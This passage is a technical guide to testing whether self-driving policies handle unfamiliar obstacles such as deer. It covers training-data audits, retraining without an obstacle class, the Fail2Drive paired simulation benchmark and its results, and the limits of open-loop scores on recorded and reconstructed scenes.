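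These losses concern road maps, so they do not show how much a familiar location would help a policy to avoid a deer. The policy could, for example, have learned to slow at a bend there because human drivers did, or it could react to any change in a view from its training data. Comparing the success rates for a deer and a pedestrian at the same place cancels some of this advantage, but both rates may still be higher than they would be at an unfamiliar location. The tester should report the distance from each test site to the nearest training frame.

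### How to carry out the audit

The auditor first lists every source the model learned from: driving logs, simulated scenes, pretraining datasets, and any older model used as a teacher. Each entry needs a version and a date. The auditor then searches these sources for the obstacle in five steps.

1. **Search the labels.** Use the original categories, before anyone merged or dropped them, and include synonyms and misspellings. Search written descriptions as well. One nuScenes scene description, for example, begins "Ped with pet", which a search for "dog" would miss.

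2. **Search the footage by text and by image.** An image-text model converts each picture and each phrase into a vector, so that a picture and a phrase that match have vectors pointing in similar directions. For a phrase with vector *u* and a frame with vector *v*, the search computes the cosine similarity

   *s* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

   and ranks the frames by *s*. The auditor should try many phrases, such as "deer beside a road at night" and "animal in headlights". An image search works the same way but starts from photographs of the class, including the actual dummy or digital model that the test will use. Small objects need special treatment. In a nuScenes front-camera image, which is 1,600 pixels wide, a deer 1.2 metres tall at 60 metres is only about 23 pixels high. A vector for the whole frame will mostly reflect the road and sky, so the auditor should cut each frame into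 overlapping tiles and search those.

3. **Inspect by hand.** People look through the highest-ranked clips and a random sample of the rest. They record whether the class is present and whether the driver responded to it. Two people should judge the doubtful cases independently.

4. **Estimate what the search missed.** There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree. If the text search finds *n*₁ clips, the image search finds *n*₂, and *m* clips appear in both results, the estimated total is

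   *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

This formula assumes that the two searches miss clips independently. Two searches that use the same image model will both tend to miss dark, distant animals, so the estimate will be too low. The auditor can also plant known examples in the data and count how many the search recovers. If a random sample of *n* unsearched clips contains no example, the share of unsearched clips that contain one is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

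5. **Report the exposure as a number.** Count separate encounters as well as frames, because one deer filmed for ten seconds is a single encounter. Give the number found, the estimated total, an upper limit, and the number of encounters in which the driver responded. List separately any data that nobody could search.

### A worked audit with invented figures

Suppose a developer claims that its policy was never trained on footage of a deer. The driving data consist of 2,000 hours of video, which the auditor cuts into 360,000 clips of 20 seconds. The figures in this example are invented.

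| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for the label "animal" | 420 clips, of which 6 show deer |
| Text search, top 3,000 clips inspected | 24 clips with deer |
| Image search, top 3,000 clips inspected | 20 clips with deer, 15 of them also found by text |
| All searches combined | 29 different clips with deer: 25 by day, 4 at night |
| Random sample of 3,000 from the remaining 355,000 clips | No deer |
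| Planted deer clips | The searches recover 24 of 25 by day and 11 of 25 at night |

The label search alone would have found only six of the 29 clips. The overlap between the text and image searches gives an estimated total of 24 × 20 / 15 = 32 clips, which suggests that the searches missed about three. They recovered 96% of the planted daytime clips but only 44% of those at night. If the planted clips are about as hard to find as the real ones, correcting for this gives about 26 daytime clips and nine at night, or 35 in all, so the searches probably missed about six.

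The random sample is only weak evidence that the training data contains no deer. It puts the upper limit on the share of clips with deer at 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so about 355 of the remaining 355,000 clips could still contain one. To lower that limit to 30 clips, people would have to inspect about 35,500 clips without finding a deer, which would take nearly 200 hours at normal playback speed. The auditor could save time by sampling more heavily from rural roads at night, where deer are more likely.

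The auditor could then report:

The driving data contain at least 29 clips with deer, or 81 per million clips. The best estimate of the total is 35 clips, and the 95% upper limit is about 385. In 12 of the 29 clips, the driver braked or steered because of the deer. We could not search the web images used in pretraining.

The developer can no longer claim that the policy has never seen a deer. It can either change the claim to "rarely seen" or remove the clips and retrain the policy.

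### Retrain without the class

Retraining is the strongest remedy because it directly measures the effect of the exposure. The developer trains one policy on the full data and another on data without the held-out class, then runs both through the same test. The developer should replace the removed clips with similar ones, such as other rural night driving, so that the second policy does not also get less training on dark roads. The developer should also train each version several times with different random seeds, since two policies trained on identical data can still behave differently.

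If *F* is the success rate of the full model and *R* the rate of the model with the class removed, the effect of exposure to class *C* is

(*F*_C − *R*_C) − (*F*_K − *R*_K)

where *K* is a familiar obstacle that stayed in both datasets. The second bracket corrects for any general loss of driving skill. Suppose the full model stops for 90% of deer and 95% of pedestrians, while the filtered model stops for 70% and 94%. The deer clips then account for 20 − 1 = 19 percentage points. If both models stop for about 90% of deer, the clips made little difference, and the filtered model's result is good evidence of generalisation within the driving data.

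When both models do badly, the comparison is hard to interpret, because twenty-nine clips may be too few to teach the full model anything about deer. A researcher who wants to study generalisation itself can instead hold out a common class, such as cyclists, so that the full model has thousands of examples to learn from. But removing every clip with a cyclist also removes much of the city driving.

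*DriveLM* (2023) comes closest to this design among published driving studies. It trained models on data from the CARLA simulator that contained no pedestrians, then tested them on frames in which a pedestrian was crossing and the correct behaviour was to stop. TransFuser++ chose the correct behaviour in 70.19% of ordinary frames but only 8.72% of the pedestrian frames. DriveLM-Agent, which builds on a vision-language model, fell from 59.63% to 4.59%.

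DriveLM-Agent had probably seen people before, because its training data included two general image collections, COCO and GQA, and COCO contains many photographs of people. But it had no driving example of stopping for a person. When the researchers added a question about whether a person was crossing the road, accuracy on the pedestrian frames rose to 27.04%. They attribute most of the remaining errors to pedestrians that the model failed to detect. When they gave the model the correct answers to the intermediate questions, accuracy reached 92.35%, but those answers appear to include what the car should do about the pedestrian, which makes the task much easier.

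*DriveLM* does not report results for a matching model trained with pedestrians and tested on the same frames. Part of the drop in performance could therefore come from the change in the test, since every pedestrian frame required a stop and the ordinary frames did not. The test was also open-loop. No published study appears to have compared matched driving policies, trained with and without an obstacle class, in closed-loop driving.

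The compute needed depends on how much of the model the developer retrains. Fine-tuning DriveLM-Agent on the CARLA data took six hours on four A100 GPUs. Training two versions with three seeds each would take 144 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a university. Repeating the vision-language model's pretraining would take far more, and few outsiders have the data.

Retraining on filtered driving data does not remove all exposure to the obstacle. The pretrained component keeps what it learned from web images and text. The driving data still includes any clips that the search missed, as well as closely related obstacles unless the developer removes them too. Engineers may also have chosen the network's design or braking thresholds after watching earlier versions fail on deer, and filtering the data does not undo those choices.

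### What an outsider can conclude

An outsider who cannot inspect a company's training data should treat a claim that the model has "never seen" an obstacle as unverified. They can ask the company which datasets it searched, how it searched them, and whether it searched the footage or only the labels, because the lack of a deer label is almost no evidence that the footage contains no deer. If the model was trained on public datasets, they can search those themselves.

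If a model was trained on the obstacle without the tester's knowledge, this undermines a successful test much more than a failed one. A car that stops for a deer may have learned to do so from deer clips. But if it repeatedly hits deer in a fair test, it handles deer badly whatever its training data contained, and earlier exposure would make the failure more worrying. An outsider without access to the data can therefore refute a claim of safe behaviour, but cannot show that a success came from generalisation.

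Testers can also make earlier exposure less likely by building a new obstacle, such as a cart with an unusual frame and load, after the company has finalised the software version. The policy cannot have trained on that cart, but it may have trained on its wheels, the person pushing it, and similarly shaped carts. Success would therefore show only that the policy handled a new example of a familiar kind of object. Only an audit of the training data, or retraining without that class of object, could support the stronger claim that the whole class was new.

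## Build a paired test in simulation

If a driving model hits a pig in a simulator, the unfamiliar obstacle may be the cause, but so could the road layout, the traffic or generally poor driving. A paired test isolates the effect of the obstacle by running the model twice at the same place with the same traffic, once with a familiar obstacle and once with an unfamiliar one, and comparing the results. A simulator makes this practical because it can restore the same starting conditions for every run.

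Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, was the first benchmark of this kind in CARLA. Its 200 short routes form 100 pairs and cover 17 classes of unfamiliar situation. The developers added 17 animal models to the simulator. They tested seven learned driving models with three random seeds each, along with a rule-based reference driver.

### Choose the change and its familiar partner

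The tester starts with a situation covered in the model's training and decides what to change. Gerstenecker and colleagues grouped their changes by the response each one requires.

| Correct response | Unfamiliar situation | Familiar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop | An animal crosses the road | A pedestrian crosses |
| | A pedestrian emerges from behind an unfamiliar object | The same, with a standard object |
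| | Something partly covers a stop sign | A clear stop sign |
| | The car ahead brakes hard without brake lights | The same, with brake lights |
| | An ordinary vehicle takes the test car's right of way | An emergency vehicle does so |
| Go round | A parked car stands at an odd angle or position | A parked car in the standard position |
| | A construction site has missing or substitute parts | A standard construction site |
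| | Unfamiliar objects block the lane | A parked car or construction site |
| Carry out a new manoeuvre | A pedestrian crosses beside a construction site | The site without the pedestrian |
| | Pedestrians walk along the lane ahead | The same road without them |
| | An object blocks the whole road for 60 seconds | The same road without it |
| | A wall, usually showing a picture of a road, blocks the way for 60 seconds | The same road without it |
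| Carry on normally | A construction site stands to the right of the road | The same road without it |
| | A construction site stands in the opposite lane | The same road without it |
| | A bus stop or advertisement shows a child or a red light | The same object without the picture |
| | Objects on or near the road leave the lane passable | The same road without them |
| | A crowd stands on the pavement | The same route without the crowd |

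### Fix the place and traffic, then swap one feature

All the routes are in Town 13, a CARLA map of about 100 km² with housing, industry and countryside. They average 219 metres, so each contains a single situation and the tester can trace a failure to it. The TransFuser++ file path in the setup instructions from Gerstenecker and colleagues includes the words "all towns", so that model may have trained on Town 13, which could raise its scores on both halves of a pair.

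Both runs in a pair use the same road layout and the same starting points and destinations for the other vehicles. The traffic reacts to the test car, so the runs diverge once the model behaves differently, which is normal in closed-loop testing. But they should match until the obstacle comes into view, and the tester can check this by comparing the logged speeds and positions. If the runs differ earlier, something other than the obstacle has affected the result.

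The tester then swaps the chosen feature and removes any other cue that would prompt the correct response. For the stop-sign routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues also removed the word STOP from the road surface in one area so that models could not rely on it. Many of their unfamiliar obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's standard objects, so models are less likely to have failed just because the new objects had a different graphic style.

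Replacing a pedestrian with a pig changes both the obstacle's class and its shape, even if the rest of the scene stays the same. To separate the effect of class from that of size, a tester could add a familiar obstacle closer to the pig's height, such as a small child.

### Check that a competent driver can pass

Fail2Drive uses a reference driver, PDMLite-F2D, to check that its routes can be solved. This driver gets every object's true position from the simulator, and its success rate was almost the same on the familiar routes (97.0%) as on the new ones (95.3%).

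This check doesn't show that the two halves of a pair are equally difficult. The developers extended the driver's rules to cover their new situations, whereas the learned models had not encountered them before.

The reference driver may also react to something that the model's cameras cannot see. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reference driver that ignores road users outside the model's field of view. It succeeded on 81.8% of routes in Bench2Drive, an older CARLA benchmark. PDM-Lite, which Fail2Drive's reference driver extends, succeeded on 92.3%. The two drivers also plan their paths differently, so the restricted view may not explain the whole difference. A tester could run the solvability check with and without this restriction and inspect any route that only the unrestricted driver passes.

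People can also try the routes themselves. Gerstenecker and colleagues provide a program for driving them with a keyboard.

### Add negative controls

Five of Fail2Drive's 17 classes are negative controls. An empty road is the right comparison for these because the correct behaviour is the same in both runs.

Controls can reveal a drop in performance that the obstacle tests miss. Zhong and colleagues let a version of SimLingo drive CARLA's training routes, then fine-tuned it on a reference driver's corrections. On Fail2Drive's new manoeuvres, the fine-tuned version had a combined score (out of 100, explained below) of 62.0, compared with 31.2 for the original SimLingo. On the negative controls, it scored 80.7, compared with 86.8 for the original. The researchers suspect that their version is too cautious near construction sites. They had also replaced SimLingo's vision-language model with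 a newer one, so the fine-tuning may not account for all of these changes.

Success rates can miss mild overcaution, because a car that slows down unnecessarily may still complete the route. The tester should also compare speeds, which is how the slowdown in PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo was found.

The control has to suit the claim being tested. Fail2Drive has no control class for animals standing harmlessly beside the road, so a model could brake for every distant deer without losing points. Anyone testing how a model responds to deer should add that control.

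### Keep the test out of training

Anyone can download Fail2Drive's routes and obstacles, so a developer could train on them and report a high score. The rules forbid training on them but allow pretraining on outside data, such as real driving and web images, so a model with a high score may still have seen these kinds of obstacles during pretraining.

Engineers can also fit a system to a test without retraining its driving model. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a supervising program and a set of driving routines to existing models without changing the models' weights. They first tested a version frozen before any revisions based on Fail2Drive, then used 68 of the benchmark's 200 routes to revise the code.

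| Driving model | Alone | With the frozen system | With the revised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |

These are average success rates across familiar and new routes. The frozen system is the fairer test of generalisation, and it still improved both models considerably. The later gains of 7 and 12 percentage points came after the engineers had worked on the benchmark.

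Huang and colleagues also report results for the 132 routes that they kept out of development. The revised system with AutoMoT succeeded on 94.7% of these routes and 77.9% of the development routes. But the held-out routes were easier, since AutoMoT alone passed 68.9% of them and 54.4% of the development routes. Splitting a benchmark by route can also put the same class of situation in both sets, so to measure how a system handles a new class, engineers have to hold out every route of that class.

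*AutoAgent0* (2026) raises a similar problem. It describes a system that checks a driving model's planned path and looks for an alternative if the path seems unsafe. The version tested on Fail2Drive added trained detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, and used 40 of the routes for calibration. It nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Whether this counts as generalisation to unseen obstacles depends on which objects the detectors were trained on.

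### Score each run and calculate the gap

The driving score for one route is

*R* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed and each *p* is a penalty factor below 1 for an infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. Suppose the factor for a collision is 0.6. A car that hits an obstacle but finishes the route then scores 60. The model's driving score is the average over all routes.

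Success rate is the percentage of routes that the car completes to the benchmark's standard, and a collision fails the route. If a model that used to drive every route cleanly starts to collide once in every ten routes, its success rate falls by 10 points, but its driving score falls by only 4 with the same penalty factor. Success rate is therefore the clearer measure for a claim about avoiding obstacles.

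Fail2Drive combines driving score *D* and success rate *S* in their harmonic mean:

*H* = 2*DS* / (*D* + *S*)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero whenever the success rate is zero. A model can therefore have a combined score of zero even if it completed most of each route before crashing.

On the familiar routes, SimLingo's driving score was 82.6 and its success rate was 79.3%, which gives a combined score of 80.9. On the new routes its success rate was 55.0%. The gap is

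79.3 − 55.0 = 24.3 percentage points

or, as a share of the original rate,

24.3 / 79.3 = 30.6%.

A report should give both figures, because "a 30% fall" could mean either.

The average gap also doesn't show what happened within the pairs. If *b* is the share of pairs in which the model passes only the familiar run, and *c* is the share in which it passes only the new run, the gap is *b* − *c*. A gap of 24 points could mean that 24% of pairs went from pass to fail, or that 34% did so while 10% went from fail to pass. In the second case, the model's behaviour varies more from run to run, or some of the new situations are easier than their familiar counterparts. The tester should keep the result of every pair, which also helps to work out how many runs are needed.

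Some faults evidently lower a route's driving score without making the route count as a failure. On the familiar routes, TCP had an average driving score of 24.7 and a success rate of 39.1%. If every successful route scored 100, the average score could not be lower than the success rate. A penalty for driving slowly is one possible explanation. Anyone who reuses the scoring program should check which faults affect each measure.

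### What the seven models scored

Each cell with an arrow gives the result on the familiar routes, then on the new ones.

| Model | Input | Driving score | Success rate | Combined score | Relative fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1% → 31.4% | 30.3 → 27.5 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3% → 27.6% | 41.2 → 33.9 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0% → 46.0% | 52.5 → 48.5 | 11.5% |
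| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7% → 56.7% | 72.4 → 61.5 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3% → 55.0% | 80.9 → 62.2 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | True object positions | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0% → 95.3% | 96.3 → 94.6 | 1.8% |

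Every learned model did worse on the new routes. The average success rate fell from 63.0% to 48.0%, and the relative fall averaged 22.8%.

Orion had the smallest relative fall in success rate but still failed on more than half of the new routes. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned models on familiar routes and the largest relative fall.

Orion and SimLingo both contain pretrained language models, but Orion had the smallest relative fall of the seven models and SimLingo had the second largest. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude from SimLingo's result that such pretraining does not necessarily help a model generalise. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in sensors, training data and design.

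The three seeds varied the simulation but not the training, so the results describe one trained copy of each model. When Zhong and colleagues trained their model three times, its success rate on the new routes had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between models may be due to chance.

### Later results

Later models have scored higher on both familiar and new routes. The table combines results collected in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) with those from *RoG-DAgger*.

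| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on new routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| RoG-DAgger | 80.3% | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The relative falls average 21.9%, almost the same as for the original seven models. BridgeDrive fails on one in 20 familiar routes but one in four new ones. Better driving has raised success in unfamiliar situations but has not narrowed the gap much.

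BLUE shows that a model can improve without generalising much better. It adds a small network that decides when SimLingo should generate a written description before acting. This raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points on familiar routes and 4.0 points on new ones, so the gap between them remained about the same.

### What the category gaps measure

Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four categories in detail for the models with the best familiar scores: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The table gives their average combined scores. The familiar scores are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores on new routes and the relative changes.

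| Category | Familiar | New | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stop | 82 | 76 | −7.2% |
| Go round | 62 | 41 | −33.6% |
| New manoeuvre | 86 | 39 | −53.6% |
| Negative control | 91 | 86 | −4.4% |

New manoeuvres caused the largest fall in score, but the final score was almost the same as in the "go round" category. The falls differ mainly because the models started from different scores on the familiar routes. In the familiar half of a "go round" pair, the car already has to steer round a parked car or construction site, which these models often failed to do. In three of the four new-manoeuvre classes, the familiar half is an ordinary road with nothing in the way.

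In the animal pairs, the car must respond to something crossing at the same place in both runs, so the gap measures the effect of replacing a pedestrian with an animal. In the blocked-road, wall and pedestrians-on-the-road pairs, only the new run contains an obstacle, so the gap combines the effect of unfamiliarity with the difficulty of having to respond at all. The same applies when a pedestrian crosses beside a construction site, because the familiar run has the site but no pedestrian.

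A tester can separate these effects by varying the object and the manoeuvre independently. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Object | One lane free | Whole road blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | 90% | 40% |
| Hay bales | 70% | 20% |

Here, replacing cars with hay bales lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points whether or not a lane is free. Blocking the whole road lowers it by 50 points with either object. If the tester had compared only an empty road, where the success rate is 98%, with a road blocked by hay bales, the gap would have been 78 points, and the tester couldn't have told how much of it was due to the bales.

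Parked cars across the whole road would still be an unfamiliar arrangement for a model trained only on obstacles it could pass. The tester could look for a closer match in the training data. For example, Zhong and colleagues list a blocked junction among CARLA's training scenarios, which might provide a familiar case of stopping and waiting.

Relative changes can also mislead when the familiar score is very low. In the "go round" category, UniAD's combined score rose by 84.2% on the new routes, but only to 13.0, which implies a familiar score of about 7. UniAD remained bad at the task. Orion's apparent improvement of 47.9% was a rise from about 23 to 34. Published comparisons should always include the original scores so that readers can see such cases.

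Each class has few pairs. The success rates that Zhong and colleagues report for individual classes are consistent with ten pairs each for animals, badly parked cars and unfamiliar objects, and five for each of the other 14 classes. With five pairs, one extra failure lowers a class's success rate by 20 percentage points in one round of testing. Repeating the runs with new seeds reduces the effect of chance at those places but doesn't show what would happen on other roads.

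### Limits of the simulator

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation because CARLA only approximates real images and traffic. But they argue that a model has to be robust in CARLA before it can be robust in the real world. They also accept that no set of tests can cover every rare situation.

Their argument is strongest for models trained in CARLA, as the seven in their study were. A model trained on real video may fail in the simulator because simulated images look different from its training images. CARLA's standard pedestrian would then be unfamiliar too, and the pair would no longer compare a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one. Before using this design on such a model, the tester should confirm that the model handles the simulated pedestrian about as well as it handles similar situations in real recordings.

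### A sketch of a pushcart pair

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a CARLA-trained model stops for a man who pushes a loaded cart into its lane. The project page from Gerstenecker and colleagues has a scenario builder that already includes a food cart. The tester would need to make the cart move with the man, and to search the training scenes in case the same cart appears at the roadside. Building a new cart would make that search unnecessary.

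CARLA's standard crossing scenarios use pedestrians, so a man on foot makes a suitable familiar partner. The tester could run five versions at each place:

| Version | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Nobody enters the lane | Drive at normal speed |
| Man on foot | He steps off the kerb and halts in the lane | Stop |
| Man with cart | He pushes the cart off the kerb and both halt in the lane | Stop |
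| Cart in front | He halts at the kerb with only the cart in the lane | Stop |
| Negative control | He waits with the cart on the pavement | Drive at normal speed |

The cart extends in front of the man, so it reaches the lane before he does. If it is 1.5 metres long and he walks at 1.4 metres per second, it arrives about 1.1 seconds earlier, and a car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in that time. If the tester started the man at the same moment in every version, the car might be 40 metres away when the cart enters the lane but only 25 metres away when the man on foot does. With the half-second reaction and 6 m/s² braking assumed earlier, the car needs 23 metres to stop, so the familiar run, with the man on foot, would be much harder. To make the runs comparable, the car should be 40 metres away when the front of whatever is crossing enters the lane.

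The tester should also check that the cart appears in both the camera images and the lidar data, since a simulated object's visible shape can differ from the shape the lidar detects. The reference driver then attempts every version, using information only about objects within the model's field of view. It may need an extra rule to treat the cart as an obstacle.

Testing the five versions at 20 places with three seeds each takes 300 runs. The places should include different road widths and backgrounds, and the cart should vary in colour and load. Otherwise the result may apply to only one cart on one kind of street.

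Suppose the model stops in 57 of 60 runs for the man on foot and 55 of 60 for the man with the cart, but in only 18 of 60 when the cart is alone in the lane. The cart-only result suggests that the model was mostly reacting to the man in its lane, and that it may hit a cart whose owner is still standing at the kerb. Without that result, the small gap between the first two would seem to support the claim about pushcarts.

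## Test on recorded, reconstructed and generated scenes

A policy trained on real video may fail in the CARLA simulator only because the images look artificial. Testers can avoid this problem by using real recordings, by rebuilding a real drive in 3D and adding an obstacle, or by having a generative model produce the whole scene, though each option has a weakness.

| Test material | Source of the obstacle | Do the model's actions change what happens next? | Main weakness |
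|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, scored on detection | A camera filmed it | No | A model can detect an obstacle and still hit it |
| Recording, scored on the planned path | A camera filmed it | No | Errors have no consequences |
| Reconstructed drive | The tester inserts a digital model | Yes | Rendering faults can change the result |
| Generated scene | A generative model draws it | Yes, if the generator responds to the car | The animal may not look or move like a real one |

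### Detecting unusual objects in recordings

The simplest test is to run a detector on pictures of unusual objects and count how many it finds. *CODA*, a 2022 collection of difficult objects, contains 1,500 real scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs, carts and pushchairs. Each object blocks, or is about to block, a path the car could take.

CODA measures average recall. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. A predicted box counts as a find if it overlaps the labelled box closely enough, and the overlap is

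IoU = (area shared by both boxes) / (total area the two boxes cover).

Average recall is recall averaged over a series of overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in the standard version. In CODA's main result the detector doesn't have to name the object correctly, so a dog labelled as a pedestrian still counts.

Detectors' average recall was roughly 30 to 50 percentage points lower on CODA than on ordinary test images. Cascade R-CNN, a widely used detector, dropped from 51.6% to 8.3%. The best detector on CODA, a version of RetinaNet, reached 12.8% overall and 9.7% on uncommon classes.

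These figures understate how many unusual objects the detectors found. RetinaNet found 23.2% at the loosest overlap threshold, and a roughly placed box may be enough to make a car brake. The developers also used a detector to select most of the scenes and discarded the objects it recognised, which made the collection harder than a random sample of unusual objects. Different cameras and countries may explain part of the drop, since average recall on common classes such as cars and pedestrians also fell by more than 21 points.

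Recall also ignores false alarms. CODA uses it because only hazardous objects are labelled in the dataset, so penalising extra boxes would also penalise correct detections of everything else. But a detector can raise its recall by drawing more boxes. One version of RetinaNet drew 86 boxes per image and scored 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and scored 8.3%. With a limit of ten boxes per image, they scored 5.4% and 5.5%. Extra boxes can make a car brake unnecessarily, so a tester should also count false alarms on ordinary roads.

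CODA's results are for the detectors of 2022 and are not evidence about a current model. Anyone who reruns the test should first check whether the test scenes overlap with the model's training data. CODA took 134 of its scenes from nuScenes, so a model trained on nuScenes may already have been trained on them.

More recent work suggests that driving models have often detected the obstacle they hit, at least when it is a vehicle. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examined crashes in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that puts another vehicle on a collision course in a reconstructed scene. The planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes.

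The researchers counted a vehicle as detected if the model's recall for it was at least 50% at distances of 5 to 35 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop under the assumptions used earlier, so a model might meet this standard but first detect the vehicle at 20 metres, too late for the car to stop. Some of the 95.9% may therefore be late detections. The share could also be much lower for pigs, because the planner was trained on vehicles.

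### Scoring planned paths on rare events

An open-loop test can score the path a model plans when it sees a rare obstacle. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo released for such tests. It contains 4,021 segments of real driving, each 20 seconds long, in 11 categories. One category, "foreign object debris", covers animals on the road, large boxes, broken glass, flooding and fire. Waymo found such events by searching its driving logs automatically and having people review the results. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, only about 0.03% of the driving qualified.

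The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the path the recorded car took. It penalises a model for passing a box on the left when the driver passed it on the right, even if both were safe. Xu and colleagues therefore had trained raters score three possible paths for each event from 0 to 10, with deductions for faults such as a collision, a late reaction or unnecessary braking. A model's plan earns points for being close to one of these paths.

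For a rated path with score *s*, the plan receives

*s* × 0.1^max(*m* − 1, 0)

where *m* is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. The formula calculates this ratio along the road and sideways, and uses the larger of the two. At speeds above about 40 km/h, the plan may differ by 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and by 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. The limits are tighter at lower speeds. The final score uses the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results at 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

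These limits are generous for a test of obstacle avoidance. Suppose a car approaches a pig at 50 km/h, and the raters gave 10 to a path that stops 2 metres short of it within 3 seconds. A plan that stops 3.5 metres beyond the end of that path would hit the pig but still score 10. One that stops 6 metres beyond the end of the path would score 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2 at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds, an average of 6.6. A tester should therefore check separately whether the planned path runs into the obstacle. The released data contain camera images, the route and the car's own motion, so the tester would have to label the obstacle's position first.

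The best scores have risen slowly. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score in the table below, from a fairly small model trained only to imitate driving. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, and *SUV* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a video generator that uses only the front camera.

| Model | Year | Human-rated score (4 to 10) |
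|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 2025 | 7.557 |
| SUV | 2026 | 7.94 |
| Poutine | 2025 | 7.986 |
| DriveMA | 2026 | 8.079 |
| GGDriver | 2026 | 8.110 |

A model can score well on this dataset without being able to handle an unseen class. The overall score averages all 11 categories, and in their comparison Sun and colleagues give separate scores only for construction sites, intersections, pedestrians and cyclists. The training segments come from the same 11 categories, so a model may have trained on animals and debris. To test generalisation, a developer would have to remove the animal segments from training and report the score on the animal segments in the test set.

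Researchers have also trained some models on the score itself. Zheng and colleagues used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward. Training on only 479 rated examples raised one version's score from 7.804 to 8.005. Such training can improve driving, but it does not penalise errors that the score tolerates, such as stopping 3.5 metres too late.

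A model can also infer the right response from the car's recent motion. Models in this test receive the car's speed and acceleration over the previous few seconds, and Xu and colleagues told raters to choose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to respond. If the car was already braking for a pig, a model could continue to brake without detecting the animal. Xu and colleagues cite studies of nuScenes in which models scored well by extending the car's past motion without using the cameras. To check whether a model is responding to the obstacle, a tester can edit the obstacle out of the images, leave the motion data unchanged, and see whether the model still plans to stop.

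### Why a good open-loop score can hide bad driving

Open-loop scores leave out the distribution shift that a model's own errors cause. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, separated this effect from that of artificial images. They reconstructed nuScenes drives in 3D and ran three planners, UniAD, VAD and LTF, on both the real and the reconstructed images. The planners' open-loop errors were very similar on both, so the artificial images made little difference as long as the car stayed on its recorded path.

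The same planners drove poorly when they controlled the car. The table gives their closed-loop results in 70 reconstructed scenes, along with those of AD-MLP, a model with no camera input.

| Planner | Route completed | Collision avoidance (out of 100) | Overall score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.4% | 56.9 | 19.4 |
| VAD | 50.1% | 68.4 | 31.9 |
| LTF | 65.2% | 71.3 | 46.7 |
| AD-MLP (no camera) | 13.4% | 80.2 | 6.5 |

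AD-MLP had the best collision score of the four, although it had no perception input. It completed so little of the route that it probably had few chances to hit anything. Closed-loop tests should therefore report a measure of progress alongside collision rates.

NAVSIM-v2, another benchmark built on real drives, is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Its developers rendered in advance the view from positions near the car's recorded path, and the benchmark scores a new plan from each position. According to Yuan and colleagues, its hard version combines 450 original observations with 5,462 reconstructed ones. LTF's collision score fell from 96.2 on the original observations to 77.8 on the reconstructed ones, and its lane-keeping score fell from 94.2 to 45.4. The benchmark can show that a model fails to recover from a bad position, but it can't test a continuous encounter,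 such as one with a deer that turns back after the car starts to brake.

### Inserting an obstacle into a reconstructed drive

Many systems reconstruct a drive using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes and colours until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recording. The software can then render the scene from new positions, which makes a closed-loop test possible.

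Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, show how to place a new vehicle in such a scene:

1. Separate the moving vehicles from the background and choose one to replace.
2. Cut that vehicle out of a single recorded image and have a generative model build a complete 3D version, including the sides that the camera never saw.
3. Scale and rotate the new vehicle to fit the recorded 3D box, then align it with the recorded lidar points.
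4. Add a flat, dark shape underneath as a shadow.
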